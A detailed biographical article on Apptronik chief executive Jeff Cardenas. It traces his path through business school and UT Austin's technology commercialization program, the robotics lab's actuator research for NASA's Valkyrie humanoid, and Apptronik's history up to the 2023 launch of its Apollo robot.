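# Jeff Cardenas: from the University of Texas at Austin to chief executive of Apptronik

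## Cardenas's path from business school to the robotics lab

Jeff Cardenas is co-founder and chief executive of Apptronik, a company in Austin, Texas, that builds a humanoid robot, Apollo, for factories and warehouses. He held both titles in November 2026, when logistics company GXO agreed to expand its trials of Apollo, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). He studied business rather than engineering, worked as a consultant, helped run a voting-app venture and learned at the University of Texas at Austin how to build companies around other people's research. The research behind Apptronik came from the university's Human Centered Robotics Lab, which engineering professor Luis Sentis leads.

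A humanoid robot has roughly the shape and reach of a person, so that it can work in places and with tools designed for people. Apptronik is a spin-out, a company formed to exploit work from a university laboratory. Forming such a company is one kind of technology commercialization. In a University of Texas at Austin (2006) announcement, John Sibley Butler, then director of the university's IC² Institute, described technology commercialization as translating an idea into a new product, a new service and, most important to him, a new venture. According to NASA, Apptronik's first job was a Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) contract, a US government research contract that only small firms can win, to work on liquid-cooled actuators. An actuator is the assembly of motor, transmission and electronics that turns a command into movement at a robot's joint.

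### Business, apps and consulting

Cardenas earned a bachelor's degree in business administration from the University of Texas at Austin in 2008. *Apptronik Co-Founder Jeff Cardenas, BBA ’08, MSTC ’13, is Building Humanoid Robots*, Gallaga's profile for the university's business school, gives the fullest account of the next few years. After graduating, Cardenas tried to start a mobile-app company but, by his account, found the market already oversaturated. He then spent four years in the technology practice of the consulting firm Deloitte, where he watched companies develop new products and worked out what kind of company he wanted to build.

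His next venture was a political technology business that went through Capital Factory, an Austin startup investor, before Apptronik, according to the investor's podcast episode *Building Robots for Humans* (2023). The show notes don't name the business, but ThinkVoting is the obvious candidate. Joseph Santori, a video-game designer who had worked on the state government's Vote Texas app in 2012, started the project that became ThinkVoting's first product, The Voting App. It gave Austin voters a mock ballot for their district, candidate information and the League of Women Voters' guide. KUT's *Austin grown voting app looks test here and expand nationally* covered the launch shortly before the November 2014 election and reported that the firm had secured $100,000 that August.

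KUT, the local public radio station, mentioned only Santori, but EFF-Austin, a local group that hosted Cardenas as a speaker in about autumn 2016, described ThinkVoting as a partnership between the two men. By then the firm had also worked with the organization Voto Latino on VoterPal, an app that used a phone's camera to scan an identity card and fill in a voter registration form. Texas law still required users to print, sign and mail the form. Cardenas complained in *These Austin App Creators Have Made It Easier Than Ever To Cast Your Vote* (2016) that such laws hindered innovation.

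### The IC² Institute and the master's degree

The IC² Institute has been part of the university since 1977 and calls itself a "think and do tank". It studies what drives economic development and has started its own programs, including a business incubator and the master's degree that Cardenas would take. He worked in its Global Commercialization Group, which ran training and advisory programs for inventors and young companies abroad. Headlines from late 2011 and early 2012 in the institute's *Latest News* mention work of this kind, including a program for entrepreneurs in India and an effort to bring Korean and Austin companies together on cancer screening.

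Cardenas's role in the group was to advise innovators in Korea and India on business development and commercializing their inventions, according to Lessie AI's *Jeff Cardenas*, an aggregator's copy of his career profile. SXSW's *Jeff Cardenas*, a speaker biography for the Austin festival, says he "managed" the group. Gallaga and the career profile both call him a consultant, which is the safer description.

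The Master of Science in Technology Commercialization taught much the same skill. Upcoming's *Master of Science in Technology Commercialization Information Session* (2012), a notice from about the time he enrolled, advertised a one-year weekend program, in Austin or online, on how to spot technologies with market potential and launch ventures around them. *Technology Commercialization*, a later University of Texas at Austin catalog entry, describes classes on alternate weekends, on Friday evenings and all day Saturday, with two intensive weeks and a trip abroad, though the timetable may have changed since he attended. The students are professionals who keep their jobs while they learn to assess a technology's commercial potential and to start and manage a company. Neither description includes laboratory research.

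That weekend format probably explains why accounts of these years disagree. Gallaga writes that Cardenas left Deloitte for the IC² Institute and enrolled afterwards, while EFF-Austin says he left Deloitte to enroll. New Equipment Digest's *Building the Future One Humanoid Robot at a Time* (2023) puts the degree before the university job. The SXSW speaker biography puts the IC² job before Deloitte, while RAISE Summit's speaker biography, *Jeff Cardenas*, puts Deloitte first.

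Cardenas graduated in 2008 and spent four years at Deloitte, so he could hardly have left the firm before 2012. He finished a one-year degree in 2013, which leaves no room for a long job at IC² in between. That job must have overlapped with his classes, followed them, or both. EFF-Austin still listed work for the university's commercialization office among his activities in 2016. Only the order SXSW gives is hard to reconcile with these dates.

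| Date | Step | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Bachelor's degree in business administration | Firm |
| 2008 or soon after | Mobile-app company | No name or dates; a matter of months if the four years at Deloitte are exact |
| About 2008 to 2012 | Deloitte | Length from his own account; start and end inferred |
| About 2012 to 2013 | Master's in technology commercialization | Year of degree firm; start inferred |
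| From about 2012 | Consultant at the IC² Institute | Start unknown; some link to the university's commercialization work still in 2016 |
| Between about 2012 and 2015 | Introduction to Sentis and Paine | Cannot be fixed more closely |
| October 2014 | Launch of The Voting App | Launch firm; date he joined ThinkVoting unknown |
| March 2016 | Director of product development at Apptronik | Month from the aggregator's copy only |

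Gallaga writes that Cardenas met Bill Welch, a retired Air Force general, at the IC² Institute. Welch became his mentor and later a co-founder of Apptronik. He introduced Cardenas to Sentis and to Nick Paine, a postdoctoral robotics researcher. Both were working on Valkyrie, a NASA humanoid for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US defense research agency's contest for disaster-response robots. New Equipment Digest omits Welch and says Cardenas met the two engineers while scouting the university for the next big technology. The two accounts of the meeting are compatible, since scouting for technologies was close to Cardenas's job, but they differ on timing. In Gallaga's account the robot was still being built, while New Equipment Digest says Sentis and Paine had already finished the contest.

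### What he was to the lab

Cardenas was a graduate student at the university that housed the lab, and later a business partner of people who worked in it. None of the published biographies mentions a research post there, a thesis or an engineering job. On Apptronik's leadership page, Paine's entry lists three degrees in electrical and computer engineering, graduate work on a robot actuator, and membership of the NASA team, where he helped design Valkyrie's actuators and developed their controllers. Cardenas's entry lists business, commercialization, Deloitte and the IC² Institute. The aggregator's profile includes "Robotics Engineering" among his skills, but nothing in the education or jobs it lists supports that.

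Cardenas has described his connection to the lab in ways that could reasonably lead a listener to conclude, mistakenly, that he helped build Valkyrie. In A3's *Designing the “Good Robot”* (2025), an interview for a robotics trade association, he called himself an "admittedly naive grad student" and said that "we came from" the lab. He had gone further in an interview with Koetsier, *Apptronik has a totally different approach to building humanoid robots* (2023), saying that "we started in humanoids when we were still working in the lab". In Pushkin's podcast *Building a Mass Market Robot* (2025), he described the NASA group as the team "we came out of".

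Cardenas was not on the Valkyrie engineering team, and when he is specific he doesn't claim to have been. In the same conversation with Koetsier, he named Paine and Sentis as the two co-founders who had been on the team. In April 2025 he told theCUBE, a technology video channel, that two of his co-founders had worked on the robot from 2013 to 2015. When he says "we" in his looser remarks, he means the company. An Apptronik press release also counts "the NASA Valkyrie" among the 15 robotic systems the company has developed, although work on that robot began before the company existed. Calling Cardenas a "grad student" is accurate, provided the reader knows that his degree was in commercialization.

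### Why humanoids

Cardenas has given much the same account of his choice many times. He had seen computers arrive, then the internet, then mobile phones, and he wanted to be early for whatever came next. He told Gallaga he was looking for something that was nowhere yet but would be "everywhere in 10 years". He told New Equipment Digest that he knew from the moment he saw Valkyrie that this was the next big thing, and he told Paine that it was "the PC moment for robotics".

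The comparison with the personal computer is about versatility. A conventional industrial robot works in a space that engineers have arranged around it. Cardenas told Pushkin's host, Jacob Goldstein, that a buyer can spend six times the price of such a robot on systems integration, the work of fitting the machine and workplace to each other, and still end up with a robot that does one thing. A humanoid would fit into the existing workplace and change jobs with its software, much as one computer runs many programs. Paine made the engineering argument that a viable humanoid might take a decade, but the effort would go into a single platform with many uses.

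Most people the founders met at the start told them that humanoids were too complicated and too expensive, and that a simpler robot would always do. Goldstein suggested a compromise in which different kinds of robot would share some core abilities. Cardenas agreed that this might work but returned to the cost of integration. In the A3 interview, he said the danger in his own approach was ending up with a "complicated special purpose robot", one that has all the expense of versatility but does only one job.

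For years, robots lacked the most important feature of the personal computers Cardenas compared them to, which was the ability to change jobs by loading another program. Cardenas told Goldstein that when Apptronik programmed a robot by hand to move boxes from a pallet to a conveyor, the work might take eighteen months, and that programming the reverse would take as long again. Only the recent generation of AI models, which learn from demonstrations, began to shorten that work. The comparison described what he hoped robots would become, but it was a poor guide to when they would. He was using it with Paine before Apptronik existed. In 2023 he told Koetsier that robotics was where the personal computer had been in 1982, and in 2025 he told theCUBE that it was like the early 1980s. By his own ten-year test, humanoids should be everywhere by now, but in October 2025 he told A3 that it was still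 early for them even in industry.

Cardenas's second reason was that, after looking into the industry, he concluded that no one was making industrial robots in the United States and thought somebody would have to. He told Koetsier that Texas was the place to do it because it already had heavy industry serving the energy business and was close to Mexican factories. In a 2026 interview with Koetsier, *Apptronik CEO on Apollo 3, Robot Park, and Google DeepMind*, he dated this concern to graduate school too.

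These recollections all date from 2023 or later, when Cardenas was running a company that sells humanoids, and they make the choice sound more settled than it was. He told A3 that humanoids had seemed an obvious future and that he was willing to spend the rest of his life on them. Yet in April 2017, about a year after Apptronik started, Texas Public Radio's *With Early Voting Comes Mobile App To Inform You On Ballot* (2017) reported that he had left his job at "a robotics startup" to run the Civic Technology Foundation full-time. The nonprofit, in practice Cardenas and Santori, was by then offering The Voting App for free and looking for ways to fund it. The station did not name the startup, but Apptronik is the only one in his record. It is unclear whether he formally left or, if he did, for how long. The aggregator's copy of his profile lists him at Apptronik continuously from March 2016,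 with a new title, vice president of strategy and product development, from September 2017.

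## The lab's work on NASA's Valkyrie and on robot actuators

The research that Cardenas set out to commercialize was mostly about robots' joints. Nick Paine spent his doctorate on a compact electric actuator for legged robots, with Luis Sentis as one of his two supervisors. Paine and Sentis then helped NASA with Valkyrie's joints, and after the robotics contest they worked on keeping motors cool.

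### A motor with a spring

Paine's doctoral thesis, *High-Performance Series Elastic Actuation* (2014), compared the available ways of driving a legged robot. Hydraulic actuators are strong for their weight but waste a lot of energy. Electric motors waste less but produce little torque (turning force) at low speed, so engineers put a large speed reduction between the motor and the joint. The reduction multiplies the torque by the gear ratio and the motor's inertia at the joint by the square of that ratio. Paine used a ratio of about 175 to 1, which makes the motor's inertia about 30,000 times larger at the joint. If such a joint hits something rigid, the impact can damage the drivetrain.

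A series elastic actuator has a spring between the transmission and the joint, which would otherwise be rigidly connected. Electric current turns the motor, and the transmission trades the motor's speed for force. The transmission pushes on the spring, which pushes on the joint, and a sensor measures how far the spring deflects. The force is the spring's stiffness times its deflection. The springs in Paine's actuator had a combined stiffness of 277 newtons per millimeter, so a deflection of 2 millimeters meant a force of about 550 newtons, enough to hold up a mass of 56 kilograms. A controller compares the measured force with the desired one and adjusts the current.

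The spring therefore serves as a force sensor, and it also softens shocks and can store energy. But it slows the joint's response, because the motor has to compress the spring further before the joint can push harder. It also makes the joint difficult to hold at an exact position.

Paine called his design the University of Texas Series Elastic Actuator, or UT-SEA. It weighed about a kilogram and used a ball screw, a low-friction threaded shaft that turns rotation into a straight push. To make it compact, he put the springs between the motor housing and the robot's frame instead of between the transmission and the joint. Paine acknowledged that this arrangement measures force less directly and protects the drivetrain less from impacts. He also ran a 48-volt motor at 80 volts, which let it spin faster and so allowed a larger speed reduction.

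In bench tests the actuator delivered 423 watts per kilogram at 54.9% efficiency, counting losses in the whole system. Paine put this power density at 6.4 times the best previously documented figure for a series elastic actuator and about twice the output of the most powerful human muscle. The tests covered one actuator, but other research groups adopted the design, and NASA drew on it for Valkyrie.

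### Who built Valkyrie

Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, led by Nicolaus Radford and Rob Ambrose, designed and built the Valkyrie robot. According to UT Austin (2014), the lab contributed expertise in rotary series elastic actuators, "inspiration" for the linear ones, help with the force controllers, and thorough testing. The linear actuators, which push instead of turning, moved the ankles and torso. Their design followed Paine's UT-SEA.

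Other parts of Valkyrie came from earlier NASA projects. In the slide presentation *Valkyrie, NASA's New Humanoid*, Radford (2014) traced the hip and knee actuators to the agency's X1 exoskeleton and the battery to Robonaut 2, its humanoid on the International Space Station. The bibliography dblp lists more than forty authors for the main scientific paper on Valkyrie, with Paine and Sentis near the end.

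NASA Spinoff's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026) dates the pair's arrival on the Johnson team to 2011, which is probably too early. The design work began in October 2012, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Happened to NASA's Valkyrie Robot at the DRC Trials*, and a team of 35 designers had assembled a first version by July 2013. The 2011 date fits the start of the lab's own actuator research better.

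The finished robot stood 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 300 pounds, according to NASA's fact sheet *Valkyrie* (2023). Its 1.8-kilowatt-hour battery lasted about an hour. It had 44 joints: seven in each arm, six in each leg, six in each hand, and three each in the torso and neck. Most of the large joints had springs, but the fingers and neck did not.

### Controlling one joint at a time

A humanoid with springs in its joints is hard to control, because every limb movement disturbs the other joints and every spring adds a motion of its own. *Actuator Control for the NASA-JSC Valkyrie Humanoid Robot* (Paine, Mehling and colleagues, 2016) described a way to divide the problem between a central controller and separate joint controllers, instead of putting everything into a single central model. Valkyrie's central controller modeled the robot as a set of rigid bodies, without the springs, and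 calculated the torque that each joint should produce. The controller at each joint then had to produce that torque without any information about neighboring joints.

The joint controller had two parts. The inner part set the motor current according to the gap between desired and measured torque and how fast that gap was changing. Paine and his colleagues tuned it with the actuator's output locked in place, the simplest case to model. In a moving robot the output is free, and the load on a shoulder changes whenever the elbow bends, so they added a disturbance observer. It compares the measured torque with what the locked-output model predicts, treats the difference as a disturbance and subtracts it from the next command. Engineers could therefore tune each actuator on a bench and expect it to need little adjustment once it was in the robot, which was an advantage on such a short schedule.

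The team measured the controller's performance on an elbow actuator. Feedback raised the limit on how fast a torque command could vary and still be followed by the actuator from 13 to 70 times a second. The smallest controllable torque was 0.002 newton-meters. When the actuator followed a command that swung up and down by 10 newton-meters, the error peaked at about 1 newton-meter, whether or not someone was pushing on the output.

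Paine and colleagues then ran four arm joints together. In one test a person moved the forearm by hand, and in the other the arm moved by itself. The largest error was 1.38% of a joint's rated torque, against 1.6% for the best earlier result they knew of. The loads were light, however, so the error looks smaller as a percentage of rated torque than it would as a percentage of the load. Raising the limit on response speed from 30 to 82 cycles a second also multiplied power consumption by 3.6 at one test frequency, and most of the extra power heats the motor.

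All of the multi-joint results came from an arm. Several weeks before the contest, NASA's team replaced the springs in Valkyrie's leg actuators with rigid material, hoping that the robot would walk better, according to a footnote in the paper. The central model of the robot's body was also inaccurate for much of its development, and the engineers had to add a mode in which each joint held its position stiffly. In the legs, the team had to give up some of the accurate force control that was the lab's specialty.

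### The December 2013 trials

The first physical round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge took place at a Florida speedway on December 20 and 21, 2013. Sixteen teams attempted eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, opening doors and closing valves, for a maximum of 32 points. DARPA (2013) reported that the Japanese company Schaft won with 27 points and that the top eight teams, the last of which scored 9, qualified for further funding of up to $1 million. Valkyrie and two other entries scored zero, according to the full list in Vision Systems Design.

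The immediate cause was a networking tool that the Johnson team had added to manage data traffic. It had worked in the garage, but on the course it blocked the operator's commands to the robot. The engineers found the fault in time for the last event of the first day, but by then the easier tasks were over. IEEE Spectrum, reporting on a talk about the project in 2014, wrote that the team had also lost about a month of development and testing to the federal government shutdown in October 2013. The team also conceded that it had spent too much of the preceding months on the robot's soft coverings and too little on software.

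Valkyrie scored zero because of bad luck, but it probably would not have qualified anyway. In rehearsals at Johnson it reliably scored 6 to 8 points, fewer than the eighth-placed team scored in Florida. Ackerman, in *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials*, defended the robot by noting that NASA had built it more or less from scratch, while Schaft had started from a proven machine. He concluded more broadly that most of the robots had adequate hardware and that software and practice had separated the teams, which was discouraging for anyone who hoped to build a business on better actuators.

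### What became of the robot

After the trials NASA made the hands more durable, redesigned the ankles and upgraded the sensors. It also brought in the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), the runner-up at the trials, to get Valkyrie walking. In their first assessment, in 2014, IHMC's engineers called the force control "really good" and said they felt comfortable working near the robot, but they wanted more movement in the hips, possibly more torque in the knees, and an easier way to calibrate the joint sensors. At that point Valkyrie could do only basic walking.

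NASA then placed copies with universities. One went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a two-year research grant, according to Robohub. Another, which NASA built in 2015, reached Scotland in spring 2016, according to the University of Edinburgh.

*Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (Jorgensen, Lanighan et al., 2019), which Sentis co-wrote, gives the clearest measure of what the robot could eventually do. In a bomb-disposal test, an operator without a direct view of the robot guided it across broken ground and through a narrow gap, after which it had to open a car door, take out a bag and shut the bag in a containment vessel. Valkyrie completed the whole sequence in 19 of 33 runs, fell in 10 and got stuck in a position it could not walk out of in the other 4. The best run took just under 27 minutes, about half of which the robot spent waiting for its operator.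 This was good progress for a machine that had scored no points six years earlier, though a failure rate above 40% would be far too high for factory work. NASA still uses Valkyrie as a testbed but was not developing new humanoids as of January 2026.

### Liquid cooling

Paine stayed at the university for a postdoctoral year and worked on cooling electric motors. A motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat. The time a robot can hold up a heavy load therefore depends largely on how fast its motors shed heat.

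Engineers describe this with thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which the windings warm up for each watt of heat. If the windings can tolerate a temperature rise ΔT, the electrical resistance is R and the thermal resistance is Θ, the largest current that the motor can carry continuously is

I = √(ΔT / (R × Θ))

Halving the thermal resistance lets the motor shed twice as much heat at the same temperature. The current, and with it the torque, can then increase by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two.

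Paine and Sentis (2015), in *Design and Comparative Analysis of a Retrofitted Liquid Cooling System*, applied this to a small off-the-shelf motor. Its thermal resistance was 1 degree per watt from the windings to the case and 7 more from the case to the surrounding air. Liquid flowing around the case could remove nearly all of the resistance between the case and the air, but none of the resistance inside the motor. Reducing the total from 8 to 1 should allow √8, or 2.83, times the continuous torque. They built a housing that circulated liquid over the motor and measured a gain of 2.58 times. Continuous power doubled, with only a small loss of efficiency. Cooling helps much less in short bursts, when the windings heat up faster than the heat can reach the case.

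The lab next combined cooling with a different kind of spring. In *Investigations of a Robotic Testbed with Viscoelastic Liquid Cooled Actuators*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2017) replaced the steel spring with polyurethane, which they chose after testing seven rubbery materials. Steel springs tend to bounce, so the motor has to damp them actively. Polyurethane absorbs some of the movement itself, so the joint can hold its position better.

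They built a leg with two of these actuators, at the ankle and knee, bolted its foot to the floor and loaded weights at the hip. One actuator held 860 newtons for five minutes while its windings settled at 115°C, below their limit of 155°C. It also produced 4,500 newtons for half a second. The leg lifted 32.5 kilograms by 30 centimeters in 0.4 seconds, and it moved a 10-kilogram load up and down twice a second. In hammer tests, the force measured at the actuator's output was much the same with or without the polyurethane, because the material sat behind the drivetrain, as the springs had in the UT-SEA. It protected the frame behind the actuator more than the actuator itself. The published power figures, including 216 watts per kilogram continuously, leave out the pump, radiator and reservoir, which together weigh about a kilogram.

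Apptronik's engineers then designed and built a two-legged robot called DRACO, and the lab supplied the control algorithms, according to UT Austin's *Luis Sentis’ Research Team Wins Best Paper Award for Innovative Actuator Design*. DRACO was a pair of legs with ten powered joints and no upper body. It stood 1.30 meters tall and weighed 37 kilograms. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Control of A High Performance Bipedal Robot using Viscoelastic Liquid Cooled Actuators*, reported that it kept its balance without support by stepping continually. The knee motors stayed below 60°C with the cooling on but passed 130°C with it off. The robot depended on a motion-capture system in the room to track its center of mass. For the balancing test, the researchers switched off force feedback in the joints because the small feet had to land precisely.

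Apptronik was founded in 2016, after the cooled motor and before DRACO. Paine became its chief technology officer, while Sentis kept his university post and served as scientific adviser. They brought a tested way to make strong, light joints and a working relationship with the engineers at Johnson, which soon led to the company's first contract. Valkyrie belonged to NASA and the lab's own machines were experiments, so Cardenas had no product to sell.

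## Founding Apptronik and building toward Apollo, 2016 to 2023

For its first five years, Apptronik supported itself by building robots for other organizations. Cardenas told A3 that the name is short for "Applied Mechatronics". Mechatronics combines mechanical, electronic and software engineering. Cardenas told Pushkin that the founders incorporated the company in 2015 and started work in 2016. They had modest expectations and an innovation grant from the university's engineering school. In Apptronik's 2023 essay *Hello Apollo*, Cardenas recalled that Paine had put their odds of success at less than 5%. Paine also feared succeeding at something too small. According to the university's summary of Texas CEO Magazine's *Robots for Humans*, his greatest fear was that Apptronik would become "a robot vacuum cleaner company".

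Apptronik's first job was the NASA contract on liquid-cooled actuators. Cardenas told Pushkin that the contract was to build Valkyrie's successor, Valkyrie 2. *Apptronik readies its humanoid robot for a summer unveil* (Heater, 2023) describes a smaller role, in which Apptronik was one of a handful of companies working on the new robot and contributed the cooled actuators. This account agrees better with NASA's description of the contract.

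### The founders

Every source that lists the founders includes Cardenas and Paine, and nearly all include Sentis. New Equipment Digest, NASA Spinoff and Oitzman (2023), in *Apptronik unveils Apollo humanoid robot*, name only those three. *Austin-based startup designing humanoid robot with NASA*, a local news report from around the end of 2022 that Apptronik republished, refers to "four men" as founders but does not name them all.

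The fourth founder could be Bill Welch, the retired general who introduced Cardenas to the engineers. Gallaga, who interviewed Cardenas, calls Welch a co-founder. *Company Profile*, a database entry on Apptronik's small-business research awards, was last edited in August 2022 and lists him as a founder and former chief executive who had recently retired.

The other candidate is Bill Helmsing, whom *Company Profile* also calls a co-founder. Two business directories, Exa's *Apptronik Executives* (2025) and Zonebourse's *Bill Helmsing*, list him with Cardenas, Paine and Sentis but leave out Welch. Zonebourse gives his role as vice president of operations from 2016 to 2023. Only *Company Profile* calls Chien-Liang Fok, an engineer, a founder.

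The evidence for Welch is stronger because it includes an article based on an interview with Cardenas, while the evidence for Helmsing comes from databases that may have copied one another. Both men were probably co-founders. Cardenas called Paine and Sentis "two of my co-founders" when he spoke to Koetsier, which suggests that there were others. The three-name lists date from 2023 or later, when Welch had retired and Helmsing had left his post or was about to.

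### The change of chief executive

Two other men, Welch and Paine, seem to have been chief executive of Apptronik before Cardenas. *Company Profile* gives no dates for Welch's time in the job. Paine held it by April 2021, when Army Applications Laboratory's *UT Spin-off to Demonstrate Robot Arm for Army Futures Command* named him as co-founder and chief executive and did not mention Cardenas. In the Texas CEO Magazine interview, also from 2021, Paine was still chief executive and Cardenas was chief strategy officer. The interview probably came late in the year, since the career profile from Lessie AI lists Cardenas as a vice president until August.

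According to Exa, Cardenas became chief executive and Paine chief technology officer in January 2022. Exa's directory is machine-generated and would be weak evidence alone, but the date fits the other evidence. *Company Profile* listed Cardenas as chief executive by August 2022, so the change must have come between April 2021 and August 2022.

Later accounts obscure the change by using today's titles to describe the founding. For example, NASA Spinoff writes that Paine and Sentis founded the company in 2016 "with CEO Jeff Cardenas", which implies that he had always held the job.

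None of these sources gives a reason for the change, but the timing suggests one. Apptronik was starting to raise outside money, hired a chief financial officer in February 2022, and was moving from contract engineering to building its own robot. Cardenas's training was better suited than Paine's to raising money and finding customers. This is an inference, and Paine may simply have wanted to return to engineering.

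### Living on contracts

Cardenas told Pushkin that when Apptronik started, no investor would back humanoid robots, especially the hardware. People commonly warned the founders against humanoids, and also advised them to work on software and AI instead of machines. Cardenas told Koetsier his answer was that the AI would eventually need a robot to run on, and no suitable robot existed. He saw humanoids as more a technical problem than a market problem, so the company started with actuators and electronics and left the higher levels of intelligence for later.

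Customers paid for this work one project at a time. "Every robot we ever made, we sold", Cardenas told Koetsier, so visitors to the company used to find few robots there. He told Heater that Apptronik had grown to 40 or 50 people before it took outside money. It was still a small business, with annual revenue that *Company Profile* puts between $2.5 million and $5 million. Koetsier estimated that it had raised $14 million or $15 million by August 2023, when some competitors had raised $100 million.

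About a year after Apptronik started, US Special Operations Command asked for "Iron Man" suits, powered exoskeletons that a soldier would wear. Cardenas thought of the suit as a humanoid robot with a person inside. Apptronik built two full-body versions, using liquid cooling and moving the actuators away from the joints, but Cardenas told Heater that the suits were heavy and their complexity was "too high".

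Apptronik developed robot legs through its partnership with the university. According to UT Austin, the lab and the company built a liquid-cooled leg together and showed it at a naval research exhibition in Washington in 2017. The two-legged robot DRACO followed.

The arms had a clearer commercial purpose. Logistics companies told Apptronik that they didn't want to pay for factory arms, which position parts to within a millimeter, when they only needed to move boxes. The Army, which had heavier loads to move, wanted to resupply self-propelled guns faster and chose Apptronik from six companies to continue developing a prototype. Apptronik built its arm in nine months of a two-year contract. The arm weighed about 200 pounds and, according to the team, could lift well over that in ammunition. Soldiers could work it by hand if the automatic controls failed. An Army project manager said the arm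 "wasn't at all" what the service had originally been looking for.

Apptronik also built humanoids for potential competitors. It worked on the humanoid programs of two large carmakers, which Cardenas has not named, and made the first prototype for Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company. In late 2020 it introduced Astra, a humanoid upper body with springs in its actuators that customers could mount on a wheeled base. Research labs bought a handful. Astra gave Apptronik practice in coordinating two arms with each other and with cameras. Apptronik built another machine, the Quick Development Humanoid, to test walking software. Cardenas said that one of the company's robots had gone from the start of design to walking in four months.

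At Apollo's launch, Cardenas gave Lazzaro (2023) a tally of Apptronik's robots, reported in *Meet Apollo, your new humanoid coworker*: more than 13 kinds of mobile robot, eight iterations of humanoids, two exoskeletons and three mobile arms. The last three figures add up to 13, so they are probably a breakdown of the total. If so, he must have been using "humanoid" broadly. Three months earlier, Heater had observed that Apptronik had shown the public only two halves of a humanoid, Astra's upper body and DRACO's legs.

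Cardenas later decided that the company had been too adventurous. If there were a hundred risks to take, he told A3, "we would take a hundred and one", and he called the experience painful. An early acquaintance criticized all of Apptronik's robots as avant-garde. Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, whose walking robots had inspired Paine, praised the team as "technically fearless". Paine argued that they had never tried strange ideas for their own sake but had worked each one out from basic principles. Both the criticism and Paine's defense seem fair in the case of the exoskeleton. The lab's experiments supported liquid cooling, but the wearer had to carry the pump, the coolant and the rest of the equipment.

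### NASA's part in Apollo

NASA remained a customer after the first contract, through its small-business awards and its Game Changing Development program. In May 2022 it gave Apptronik an $898,745 contract for a self-balancing mobile robot that could handle objects, according to *80NSSC22CA190*, an entry in HigherGov's database of government contracts. The contract was a Phase III award, for companies in the SBIR program that are turning earlier research into something usable. HigherGov estimates that it supported about three full-time jobs. NASA later moved the contract's end date from November 2022 to April 2024.

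In fall 2022 Apptronik announced that it was working with NASA on a humanoid called Apollo. The May contract was probably part of that partnership, since Paine remembers a contract for "something we could take to market", but no source links the two explicitly. NASA says it helped make the robot modular and helped with software and movement that would be safe around people. Samuel Alex Sowell, an engineer at Johnson, said his colleagues helped with the first design and were "more hands-off" with the second.

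Apptronik designed Apollo, with advice and modest funding from NASA. Cardenas wanted to sell the robot to warehouses first, but NASA continued to fund the company because the technology might one day return to space. Local news presented Apollo as an assistant for astronauts on the Moon and Mars.

### The first Apollo

Apptronik unveiled Apollo on August 23, 2023. Apptronik (2023) called it "the world's most capable humanoid robot" in a press release that included no test or comparison to support the claim. Cardenas dedicated the robot to Gerardo Bledt, a leader of the humanoid work who had drowned a few months earlier.

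Apollo stood 5 feet 8 inches tall, weighed 160 pounds and could lift 55 pounds. It was six inches shorter than Valkyrie and little more than half the weight. Because it was roughly human size, it could work in warehouses built for people. Its battery lasted about four hours, compared with one hour for Valkyrie, and staff could swap it for a charged one so the robot didn't have to stop to recharge. Cardenas's goal was 22 hours of work a day, which would take five or six batteries.

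Cost shaped much of the design. Cardenas told Koetsier that Apptronik wanted to build each robot for less than $50,000, a manufacturing target that people often repeat as a price. He would say only that Apollo should sell for about as much as a new car. He has argued that the target is reasonable because a humanoid contains about 4% as much raw material as a car, including some $300 worth of aluminum. But metal is not the expensive part of a humanoid, which has more than 30 motors. Even if the whole $50,000 went on its joints, each could cost no more than about $1,670.

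Apptronik designed its own actuators for Apollo, mostly linear ones. Cardenas told Heater that they had about a third fewer components than those in conventional arms and took about a third of the time to assemble. After the pandemic's supply shortages, the company also avoided depending on any single supplier for a core part. The press release and Oitzman's report don't mention liquid cooling. If Apollo didn't use it, Cardenas had begun to take fewer risks.

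The body was modular, so a customer could put the torso on legs, wheels or a fixed stand, change the hands, or add sensors to the head. Cardenas expected legs to win in the end because wheels cannot go everywhere people can, and he asked skeptics to imagine getting around in a wheelchair. But a robot on legs can fall over. The modular design let Apptronik, which had already built humanoids on wheels, sell to customers who disagreed with him.

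Apollo's first hands were simple grippers with at most one powered movement. Cardenas called the work they could do "gross manipulation", meaning tasks such as lifting a box or a plastic tote between two arms. He told Oitzman that a humanoid would eventually need proper hands, because most human work takes some dexterity. Dexterous hands were difficult, but other companies could supply better ones later, and he saw demand for tens of thousands of robots that could only move boxes.

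This was sensible for a first product, but it postponed the versatility that was his main argument for humanoids. In a launch-day news report that Apptronik republished, Cardenas adopted a distinction between "general-purpose" and "multi-purpose" robots from an earlier conversation with the reporter. Apollo would first have to do one useful task, then three or four, before trying for hundreds. While it could do only one, it would be close to the complicated special-purpose robot that he later warned against.

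For safety, Apollo was designed to slow down as a person approached and stop if the person came too close. Its joints controlled force as well as position, like those of the lab's robots. If it tripped, it would curl up to limit damage to itself and its surroundings.

Apptronik also wanted Apollo to look friendly, because people would have to feel comfortable working beside it. It hired the design firm argodesign, which gave the robot round camera eyes, a simple mouth on an electronic-paper display and a chest screen that told coworkers what it was doing. Heater compared the head to an old iMac and welcomed the change from the dark, faceless look of its competitors. Cardenas told A3 that he thought about how it would feel to stand in a room full of these robots, and that he used a "kid test", meaning that he wanted a child to find Apollo exciting. Many of the founders' children had grown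 up around the machines. The test is a reasonable guide to whether a robot looks frightening, but a friendly face does not make 160 pounds of moving machinery safer, and it could even encourage people to stand too close.

The robot on show was an early version that Apptronik called its alpha unit. Company videos showed it walking, unloading a trailer, stacking a pallet and picking cases. Engineers had already begun designing the next version for trials at customers' sites in 2024, and Cardenas hoped for a commercial launch at the end of that year. In a 2024 profile, Gallaga described robots at the company's headquarters that were mounted on chairs or hanging from cables and did not yet walk around on their own.

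### The argument from labor

At the launch Cardenas presented Apollo as an answer to a shortage of workers. Put together from the press release and his interview with Lazzaro, his argument runs as follows:

1. Warehouses and factories have jobs that they cannot fill.
2. People avoid these jobs because the work is exhausting and can injure them.
3. A humanoid can take over the worst parts of the work.
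4. The people it relieves can then do what they are better at and enjoy more.

He concluded that humanoid robots were "a necessity" and that workers would benefit from them.

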